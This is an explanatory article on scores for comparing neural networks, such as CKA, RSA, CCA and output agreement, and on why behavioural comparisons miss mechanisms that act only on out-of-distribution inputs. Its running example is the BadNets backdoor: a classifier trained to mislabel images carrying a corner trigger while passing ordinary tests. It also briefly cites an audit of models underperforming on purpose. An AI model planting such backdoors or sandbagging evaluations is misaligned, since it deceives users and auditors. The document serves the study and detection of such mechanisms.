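# Comparing neural networks by behaviour or by weights, and the out-of-distribution mechanisms that behavioural measures miss

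## What is compared when two networks are compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, which are set from examples during training. Two networks that learned the same task may be very similar or hardly alike, and researchers have proposed dozens of scores to measure how similar they are. Most of these scores require running both networks on the same inputs and comparing their outputs or intermediate results. A smaller group uses only the coefficients and needs no data. The two approaches can disagree because a network may contain a computation that does nothing on ordinary inputs but changes the result on unusual ones. If two networks differ only in such a computation, comparing them on ordinary inputs will show no difference.

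### Layers, weights, activations and outputs

A network transforms its input in steps called layers. Take a picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, which a computer stores as 784 brightness values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those values by its own coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The second layer does the same to the activations of the first, and so on. In symbols, layer $i$ computes

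$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the list of activations from the layer before ($a_0$ is the input itself), $W_i$ is a table of weights, $b_i$ is a list of constants that training also sets, and $\phi$ is the fixed function. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces the outputs. For a digit classifier these are ten numbers, one per digit, which a final step converts into probabilities, and the digit with the highest probability is the network's label for the picture.

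A network's weights are fixed after training, while its activations and outputs depend on the input. A behavioural measure is a similarity score computed from what two networks do on a set of inputs. Output measures compare only the final outputs, for instance by counting how often the two networks choose the same label. Activation measures, such as the widely used centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), compare the activations of chosen layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey both kinds in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, calling them "functional" and "representational" similarity. They stress that each gives a partial view, since two networks can produce similar outputs from quite different activations. Many output measures require only the ability to send a network inputs and read its answers, so they work on a commercial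 model whose owner keeps the weights private.

A dataset-independent measure compares networks using their weights, without running them on sampled data. Comparing the weights number by number works poorly, because reordering the neurons inside a layer changes the table of weights but not the function the network computes (a weight symmetry). More careful scores, such as tensor similarity, correct for this but work only on particular kinds of network.

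### A digit classifier with a mark in the corner

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied what a dishonest firm could do if a customer paid it to train a digit classifier. They took some pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, lit up a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and gave them false labels. They then trained an ordinary classifier, with about 280,000 weights, on a mixture of these and normal pictures. An honestly trained classifier of the same design was right 99.5% of the time. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the tampered network's error on unmarked pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's and sometimes slightly lower, so it would have passed a customer's test on his own pictures. On marked pictures, it gave the attacker's label more than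 99.9% of the time.

The mark is a trigger, an input feature that switches on a mechanism. A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that produces a particular effect on its output under particular conditions. Most mechanisms are harmless. For example, a few neurons might respond to closed loops and help the network tell an 8 from a 3. A backdoor is a mechanism that someone has trained into a network to change its output only when a trigger is present.

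Gu and colleagues explain how a backdoor could work by describing two networks side by side. One classifies the digit, the other detects the trigger mark, and a final step lets the second network's output override the first's. A real attacker cannot add a second network, because the customer has specified the layers, so training has to encode the detector in the existing weights. In a further experiment with photographs of traffic signs, Gu and colleagues located such a detector in three groups of neurons in a late layer, which were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

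Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, built a version of the example to test similarity scores. Their network classified photographs of house numbers and learned to label any photograph with a trigger, a small black diamond in the upper right corner, as a 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on normal test photographs was 81%.

Comparing the honest classifier with the tampered one by behaviour requires choosing pictures to run them on. The input distribution is the probability distribution those pictures come from, here something like "digits as MNIST's writers wrote them". The sample is the finite set actually drawn. The support is the set of inputs to which the distribution gives any probability, and for pictures it is a tiny fraction of the inputs the network accepts. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about $10^{1888}$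 different pictures of 784 pixels. Nearly all of them look like static, but the classifier assigns a digit to every one.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the input distribution never produces, or produces so rarely that a sample is unlikely to contain it. As far as the dataset can show, MNIST's distribution never produces the corner mark, since Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in all the unmarked pictures. A car's camera could film a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, but hardly ever will. The researchers put such a note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the tampered network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

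### Three meanings of "the same network"

Somebody who says that two networks are the same may mean that they gave the same outputs on the sample. The claim may also be that they would give the same outputs on every possible input, which is functional equivalence. Or it may be that they reach their outputs by the same internal computation. Networks with a single number as input are enough to pull these apart:

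- On a sample of positive numbers, $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ give the same outputs, but at $-3$ they give $-3$ and $3$.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ both equal the absolute value of $x$ everywhere, but the former uses two neurons, one for each sign, and the latter uses one neuron and a direct path from input to output.

The honest and tampered digit classifiers are a larger example of the case in the first line. They compute different functions, even though they almost always assign the same labels to unmarked pictures.

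Two systems can compute the same function in different ways, a distinction familiar to people studying the mind before it mattered to anyone training networks. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function. He called them strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, which is roughly the set of basic operations available to the algorithm.

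*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example of weak equivalence without strong equivalence. One network has four noisy units whose connections form loops, and the other is a chain that carries signals only forwards. At the moment the answer arrives, both have exactly the same probability of each output for each input. Setting the input and reading that output therefore cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

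Ordinary training produces such differences too, without anyone designing them. The same researchers trained 30 networks to track whether a stream of ones and zeros had so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer in each network. To test a group, they copied its activations from a run on one stream into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

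Unlike the other two meanings, the third depends on how much detail two computations must share to count as the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list and check the result, and two count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva treat the four sorting procedures as different computations, but also report that networks built on them resemble one another far more than they resemble networks built on the counting procedures.

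In the same way, two papers that disagree about clock arithmetic can both be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. To compute sums such as 8 + 6 = 2 (modulo 12), a network can place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, a procedure called the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks with much the same structure often use a different procedure, the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined a network of each type and concluded that, although their individual neurons differ, both carry out the same more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem (a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders).

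Functional equivalence requires no such choice, and it is the meaning that matters most for backdoors. If two networks agree on every input, no trigger can make only one of them misbehave, however differently they compute. Someone who wants to explain how a network works also needs the third meaning, and has to specify the level.

### Why researchers compare networks

Much of the demand for comparing networks comes from interpretability research, which studies how networks arrive at their outputs. A large network is too complex to understand directly, so researchers replace parts of it with simpler ones and then need to know whether the simpler version does what the original did. One popular replacement is the transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own neurons active at a time.

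*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can go wrong even with the absolute-value network above, applied separately to each number in a list. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate that network on data in which one particular list made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder developed a neuron devoted to that list, which supplied the right answer from memory. The original network has no such neuron. Such a transcoder can score well on the data and still behave differently from the original on other inputs. Olah presents the result as preliminary and notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the original because it must match it after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would probably be the same program.

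A small network can also stand in for a large one. Sun and Toneva compared language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". The comparison indicated that models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters carry out the same procedure, so a researcher could study the small one and apply the findings to the large one. The comparison used 200 sentences of this type, so it supports this substitution only for this task.

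Another use is to follow a single network through training by comparing saved copies, called checkpoints. This can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. He and colleagues found such a change in one language model on a similar task. During the second half of training, the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) sufficient to carry the answer grew from two to three and then shrank back to two, while accuracy held steady. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used checkpoints to test the similarity scores themselves. They trained a house-number classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, and later removed the 9 and brought it back, so they knew in advance which checkpoints should differ and in which output.

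Finding out what fine-tuning changed is the use of comparison closest to the corner-mark example. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a narrower set of examples, and comparing the result with the original is called model diffing. The customer who bought the tampered digit classifier had no untampered copy to compare it with, but the owner of a fine-tuned model often has the original. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning takes so little computation compared with the original training that it probably adjusts existing behaviour more than it creates anything new, which makes the difference between the two models easier to study than either whole model. But an unwanted change may appear only in rare contexts that nobody thought to test. Kocher and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which a team had to work out which of five models were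 underperforming on purpose, and on which tests. The team classified one of the five correctly.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two methods each found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of Google's Gemini. The same methods were also used to compare Gemma, Google's smaller open model, with a version fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Both described real differences, but these were all side effects of the fine-tuning, and neither method found the assumption itself.

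## How output and activation measures are computed from a sample

To compute any behavioural measure, a researcher draws $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, runs both networks on all of them and records the results in the same order. The measures differ in what they record and how they reduce it to a single number.

### Comparing outputs

For two classifiers $f$ and $g$, the simplest output measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs to which both assign the same label:

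$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_n) = \arg\max_c g_c(x_n)\big]$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to class $c$, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs, because they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. The low error rates of Gu and colleagues' clean and tampered digit classifiers therefore imply that the two agree on at least 98.8% of unmarked pictures.

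The agreement rate throws away how confident each network was. The Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps that information. For one input, let $p$ and $q$ be the two lists of class probabilities and $m$ their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

and the score is the mean over the $N$ inputs. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the networks give no probability to any class in common. If one network splits its probability 90 to 10 between two classes and the other splits it 60 to 40, the labels agree and the divergence is 0.09.

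A third option treats all the outputs of each network as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(f,g) = \frac{\sum_n f(x_n)\cdot g(x_n)}{\sqrt{\sum_n \lVert f(x_n)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n \lVert g(x_n)\rVert^2}}$$

This also works for outputs that aren't probabilities. It equals 1 when one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's.

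All three are easy to calculate because an output has a fixed meaning. The fourth output of a digit classifier is the probability of a 3 in both networks. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues point out that if a score ignored the order of the outputs, two networks could count as equivalent even when each was certain of a different class. The fourth neuron of a hidden layer has no such fixed meaning, so comparing activations takes more work.

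### From activations to a similarity matrix

The activations of a hidden layer with $p$ neurons on the sample form a table $A$ with $N$ rows and $p$ columns, in which row $n$ corresponds to input $x_n$. The chosen layer of the other network gives a table $B$ with $N$ rows and $q$ columns. The rows of the two tables correspond because both networks received the same inputs, but the columns need not, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and $p$ may differ from $q$. Subtracting one table from the other would therefore be pointless.

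Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, uses this correspondence. It first compares the inputs with one another inside each network, then compares the networks. For every pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, a researcher calculates the similarity between rows $i$ and $j$ of $A$ and enters it in an $N \times N$ table, the representational similarity matrix (RSM). The same procedure on $B$ gives a second RSM of the same size, even if the layers have different widths. Each matrix is symmetric, so the researcher lists only the $N(N-1)/2$ entries below its diagonal. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists.

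The recipe leaves open how to compare rows and how to compare the lists. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation for the rows and Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, for the lists. Others use Euclidean distances between rows. Two papers that both report "RSA" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) fixes both choices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks, and it takes four steps:

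1. Centre the columns of $A$ and $B$, that is, subtract from each neuron's activations their average over the sample.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives the similarity matrices $K = AA^\top$ and $L = BB^\top$.
3. Multiply $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the lengths of the two matrices, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

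where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first form is a cosine between two tables of similarities. In the second, each entry of $B^\top A$ is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between one neuron of the first network and one neuron of the second. The two forms always give the same number, so comparing the similarity structure of the inputs amounts to adding up squared covariances over all pairs of neurons.

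Most layers have activations with a large average. Without centring, that average would add a similar amount to every entry of both matrices, and almost any two layers would look alike. When a researcher replaces the dot product with another similarity function (a kernel), they centre the kernel matrix itself, replacing $K$ with $HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The numerator, divided by $(N-1)^2$, is then the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians developed to test whether two variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues tried both a Gaussian kernel and the dot product and got similar results in most experiments.

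Their main evidence for CKA is a matching test. They trained ten networks of the same design on small colour photographs, starting from different random weights, and used each similarity score to match every layer to its most similar layer in the other networks. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, while five scores based on canonical correlation, described below, found it between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. On Transformers, the design behind today's language models, the gap disappeared and all the scores did better than chance. The test measures whether a score detects what independently trained networks have in common, so the result is only weak evidence that CKA detects small differences.

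### Two units on four inputs

A layer with a single unit is enough to follow the whole calculation by hand. Suppose that on inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ the unit in one network has activations $u$ and the unit in the other has activations $v$:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $v$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both lists already average zero, so they need no centering. With one unit per layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation, $(u \cdot v)^2 / (\lVert u\rVert^2 \lVert v\rVert^2)$. The dot product is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$, so linear CKA on all four inputs is 0, the lowest possible score.

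The CKA between the same two units depends on which inputs are sampled. On $a$ and $d$ alone, both units have activations $(1, -1)$ and CKA is 1. On $b$ and $c$ alone, the units' activations are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. They have opposite signs on both inputs, but CKA squares their dot product of $-2$, so it is again 1. On any three of the four inputs, CKA is 0.25.

The two perfect scores are partly due to the tiny sample. After centring, any layer's activations on two inputs are opposites, so the standard formula gives 1 for every pair of layers whose activations both differ between those inputs. On $a$ and $b$ it gives no score, because $u$ is constant there and the denominator is zero. The automatic score of 1 is an extreme case of a known upward bias, which is worst when a layer has more neurons than the sample has inputs. An alternative estimate of HSIC removes the bias by leaving out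 the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself, and correcting the remaining sum. It requires at least four inputs, and on $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ it changes the score from 0 to $-0.5$.

Published work uses different versions of the same similarity measure. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA they found in five code repositories. The versions gave widely different scores on the same pair of synthetic datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one into another, so CKA scores from different papers may not be comparable.

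### Changes that leave a score the same

Linear CKA doesn't change when a layer's activations are rotated, which means replacing $A$ with $AQ$ for a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$. This leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, because $(AQ)(AQ)^\top = AQQ^\top A^\top = AA^\top$. Here $Q$ can also be a reflection, which explains the perfect score for opposite signs on $b$ and $c$, or a reordering of the neurons, which any sensible score must ignore. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number doesn't change linear CKA either, because the number cancels in the division. RSA behaves the same way if it uses Euclidean distances. If it uses Pearson correlation between rows, a rotation can change the score, because Pearson correlation subtracts each row's average across neurons and a rotation changes that average.

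Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes one weighted sum of the first layer's neurons and one of the second's, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the sample: $\rho_1 = \max_{w,v} \mathrm{corr}(Aw, Bv)$. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones until it has as many correlations as the narrower layer has neurons. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Any invertible linear map of the activations leaves the score unchanged, because the mapped neurons yield the same set of weighted sums. The argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer could undo them by adjusting its own weights, so they don't change what the network can compute. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that if both layers have at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs, and their activations have full rank,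 every score that ignores these maps gives the same result whichever layers it compares. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants meant to reduce this problem. SVCCA first discards the directions that carry the last 1% or so of the variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

Orthogonal Procrustes turns one table of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains:

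$$d(A,B) = \min_{Q}\lVert AQ - B\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert A^\top B\rVert_*}$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zero means a perfect fit. Unlike CKA, this is a true distance, in that going from one network to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Doubling one layer's activations changes it, though, and researchers often rescale both tables first. For the two units above, the distance is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ on all four inputs and 0 on either pair.

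| Score | Reordered neurons | Rotation or reflection | Common rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes |
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes |
| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, not rescaled | no effect | no effect | changes | changes |

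CKA ignores rotations of the activations but not uneven stretching, and Kornblith and colleagues justify this by how networks train. If a network's starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, rotating the activations doesn't change how training is likely to proceed, but stretching some directions more than others does. They also found that a layer's activations vary most in similar directions across trained networks, which is information that a score unaffected by stretching cannot use.

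### The input distribution in the formula

Each score on a finite sample estimates a quantity that would result from an unlimited number of draws. Write $P$ for the input distribution. The output measures that average over inputs estimate

$$D_P(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[d(f(x), g(x))\big]$$

where $d$ is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, or else the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The cosine is a ratio of such averages, $\mathbb{E}_P[f\cdot g]$ divided by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\lVert f\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}_P\lVert g\rVert^2}$.

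For linear CKA, let $h_f(x)$ and $h_g(x)$ be the activations of the chosen layers and $\mu_f$ and $\mu_g$ their means under $P$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_P = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{fg}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma_{ff}\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_{gg}\rVert_F}, \qquad \Sigma_{fg} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(h_f(x)-\mu_f)(h_g(x)-\mu_g)^\top\big]$$

with $\Sigma_{ff}$ and $\Sigma_{gg}$ defined in the same way. The distribution appears in all three covariances and again inside the means. In an output measure such as the agreement rate, each input makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. In CKA an input's contribution depends on which others are present, and so two pairs of inputs that each score 1 can score 0 together.

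Drawing more inputs makes the estimate more precise. Kornblith and colleagues note that the error in HSIC shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the estimate converges to the value for $P$. A million more ordinary digits would measure more precisely how similar the honest and tampered classifiers are on ordinary digits, but their similarity on another distribution may be higher or lower. Klabunde and colleagues warn in their survey that high output similarity may only mean that the inputs were easy to classify, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to enlarge the differences.

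### Directions count by their variance

Even a mechanism that is active on the sample may have almost no effect on CKA. To see why, break each layer's activity into principal components, uncorrelated patterns ordered by how much of the variance they carry. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th pattern in the first layer, written as a list of $N$ numbers of length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the corresponding eigenvalue of $AA^\top$, which is proportional to the variance along that pattern. Let $v_j$ and $\kappa_j$ be the same for the second layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that

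$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i\,\kappa_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\kappa_j^2}}$$

The mean squared canonical correlation is the same double sum without the $\lambda$s and $\kappa$s, divided by the number of neurons in the narrower layer. CCA therefore counts all patterns equally, while CKA weights each match by the variances of the two patterns.

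The weighting is steep because the eigenvalues enter the denominator squared. Suppose two layers share one pattern with eigenvalue 100, and each has a second pattern with eigenvalue 1 that is uncorrelated with everything in the other network. Each layer then lacks one of the other's two patterns, so the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5, but linear CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 1^2) = 0.9999$. Raising the eigenvalue of the unshared patterns to 10 lowers linear CKA only to 0.99.

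This would be harmless if a feature's variance reflected how much the network's outputs depend on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested that assumption by training networks on tasks they controlled completely. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to give the value of a single position (the easy feature), and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other positions was odd (the hard feature). Both outputs were equally important to the task, and both were perfectly accurate on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of one network, its output for the easy feature remained perfect, while its output for the hard feature was no better than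 chance. Restoring accuracy on the hard feature required at least four components.

They then used RSA, with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation, to compare many small networks that had each learned some pair of features. Networks trained on the same pair should have been the most similar. Instead, two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Cosine distance gave similar results. RSA therefore misjudged the networks' similarity here, even on inputs where every feature was active and every network answered correctly.

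How much variance a feature takes up also depends on how common it is. Features present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it, even though the networks had learned both perfectly. This matters for any mechanism with an uncommon trigger. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap between easy and hard features but didn't close it. There were also exceptions to the pattern. Some networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) represented the hard feature slightly more strongly, and one type of image classifier represented shape more strongly than colour despite learning colour sooner.

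### Copies, distances and what a high score guarantees

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to what a network computes, such as duplicated neurons (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026, *Contravariance Theory*). For example, one layer might have two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, while another has nine copies of the first neuron and one copy of the second. If the next layer divides its weights on the nine copies by nine, the two networks are functionally equivalent, but linear CKA between the layers is 0.78 because the copies inflate one pattern's variance. Yamins and Nayebi show that such differences can completely dominate an RSA comparison, and they propose ways to remove them before comparing.

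Their larger claim is that the choice of score matters less than it seems. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no redundant neurons, and a linear map relates their activations in each of two adjacent layers, then the individual neurons in the earlier layer must match between the networks, except for scale. High CKA helps to meet the linear-map condition, since a nearly perfect linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit after rescaling. However, the theorem covers only neurons that the task uses, and a ReLU neuron counts as used only if some of the task's inputs switch it on and others switch it off. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a hidden mechanism's trigger detector if it stays off throughout the task.

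In practice the scores agree only moderately. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many models with brain recordings in which RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64 across models and each correlated at around 0.7 with a score based on linear regression.

A different kind of disagreement concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that more capable models come to represent the world in the same way. The original evidence came from neighbour overlap, which measures how often two models place the same inputs closest to a given one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the later dispute to differences in what the scores depend on. Linear CKA depends on all the distances between inputs, apart from their overall scale, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest. Stretching large distances more than small ones can therefore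 lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours. If a unit has activations 0, 1 and 3 on three inputs, and its counterpart has 0, 1 and 9, the distances have the same order in both, so RSA with Spearman correlation gives 1, but linear CKA gives 0.95.

Shi and colleagues also show that the trend in CKA with model size can depend heavily on how the score is corrected for chance and which layers are compared. Critics of the hypothesis had corrected CKA by shuffling one model's inputs and recalculating, which largely removed the rise in CKA with model size. But they had used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the chance level of that maximum rises when a layer's variance spreads over more directions. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed depth, the trend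 in CKA with language-model size kept its sign after correction.

### Whether any score wins overall

With so many ways to go wrong, it would help to know which score works best. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran 24 activation measures through six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests take outputs as the standard. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, then checked whether pairs with less similar activations also differed more in accuracy, or in their individual predictions as measured by disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The other four tests use models that should differ by construction:

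- models trained on correct labels against models trained on partly or wholly random ones;
- models trained with different amounts of a shortcut, an artificial feature that leaks the right answer;
- models trained with different amounts of augmentation, that is, with altered copies of the training data;
- layers of a single model, where layers further apart should be less similar.

No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used form of neighbour overlap, was best on images. Orthogonal Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, and neither RSA nor SVCCA stood out.

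The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether a score can tell mechanisms apart. Linear CKA separated the groups perfectly for one image classifier, with a score of 1.00. For the language model BERT on film reviews, it scored 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. This test is still easier than detecting a backdoor, because the researchers added random shortcuts to the comparison inputs so that any mechanism relying on them could respond. The augmentation test instead compares all the models on unaltered data. Linear CKA scored 0.90 for the same image classifier and 0.61 for BERT, so the differences in training were partly detectable on ordinary inputs.

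Klabunde and colleagues compared only last-layer activations in most of these tests, and they acknowledge that they couldn't fully control what each model learned. They advise choosing a measure to suit the task. Based on their results, that would mean CKA or the related distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for image models and neighbour-based measures for graphs.

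## How the choice of inputs changes the score

Even with the same measure, the score for two networks depends on the inputs. To find out how much the images affect the score, researchers have kept the networks fixed and changed the dataset.

### The same models on 23 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, from everyday photographs to textures and medical images. They calculated linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated the scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset. The correlation is high if the same pairs of models are relatively similar on both datasets, even when the scores themselves are quite different.

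The ordering of the model pairs by similarity mostly carried over from one dataset to another, but the absolute scores did not. The mean correlation across all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At a correlation of 0.756, the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variance on the other. Someone who knew only the ImageNet scores could make a decent guess at which models would be most alike on photographs of flowers, but not at how alike they would be. Scores varied most between datasets for pairs with middling average similarity and less for pairs with very high or very low averages, which is partly to be expected because the score is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

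The stability of the ordering depended mainly on what the models were trained to do. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts. Their similarities were the most stable, even when they were compared with another kind of model. Supervised models, which learn to name the object in a picture, had the least stable similarities, especially when compared with image-text models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Image-text models were the most similar to one another. Model size mattered less, and whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network hardly mattered.

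Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on labels or text ties a model's features to the categories it has seen, which makes comparisons unreliable on images of anything else. They also note that the layer they recorded for self-supervised models may be further removed from the model's task, and that this alone could make the similarities more stable.

Photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images gave orderings that matched those of hardly any other dataset. Models with similar activations tended to have similar accuracy on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, but this link was weak on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar activations.

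### Ordinary inputs and shifted ones

Ciernik and colleagues' datasets differ, but they are all standard collections. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) found that scores changed when the comparison inputs were out of distribution, or covered only a small part of the training data, such as a single class. But relative comparisons, such as "model A is more similar to B than C is", changed little, at least on what the researchers call "reasonable datasets". Klabunde and colleagues report in their survey that the input distribution significantly affected both CKA and Orthogonal Procrustes. Similarity on in-distribution inputs correlated significantly with similarity on out-of-distribution inputs, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the dataset.

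Output measures show a similar pattern. Baek and colleagues (2022), cited by Ciernik and colleagues, ranked pairs of ImageNet classifiers by how often they agreed and found that the ranking generalised to out-of-distribution data. But Klabunde and colleagues note that the level of agreement depends on the models' accuracy, the number of classes and how common each class is. For example, two classifiers that guess at random agree half the time if there are two equally likely classes and a tenth of the time if there are ten.

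These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to rank models. They are much weaker evidence about any particular pair, because a correlation over 2,016 pairs would barely change if the two models in a single pair were completely dissimilar on only one of the datasets.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can get a high score simply because they received the same pictures. Nearly identical pictures produce nearly identical activations in the early layers of almost any network, including one with random weights. Each network's similarity matrix therefore resembles that of the raw pictures, so the two networks' matrices resemble each other.

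Suppose two networks' matrices each combine ten parts of a shared input-similarity pattern with one part of the network's own pattern. If the three patterns have equal length and are uncorrelated, the cosine between the matrices is $100/101 \approx 0.99$, even though the networks' own patterns have nothing in common.

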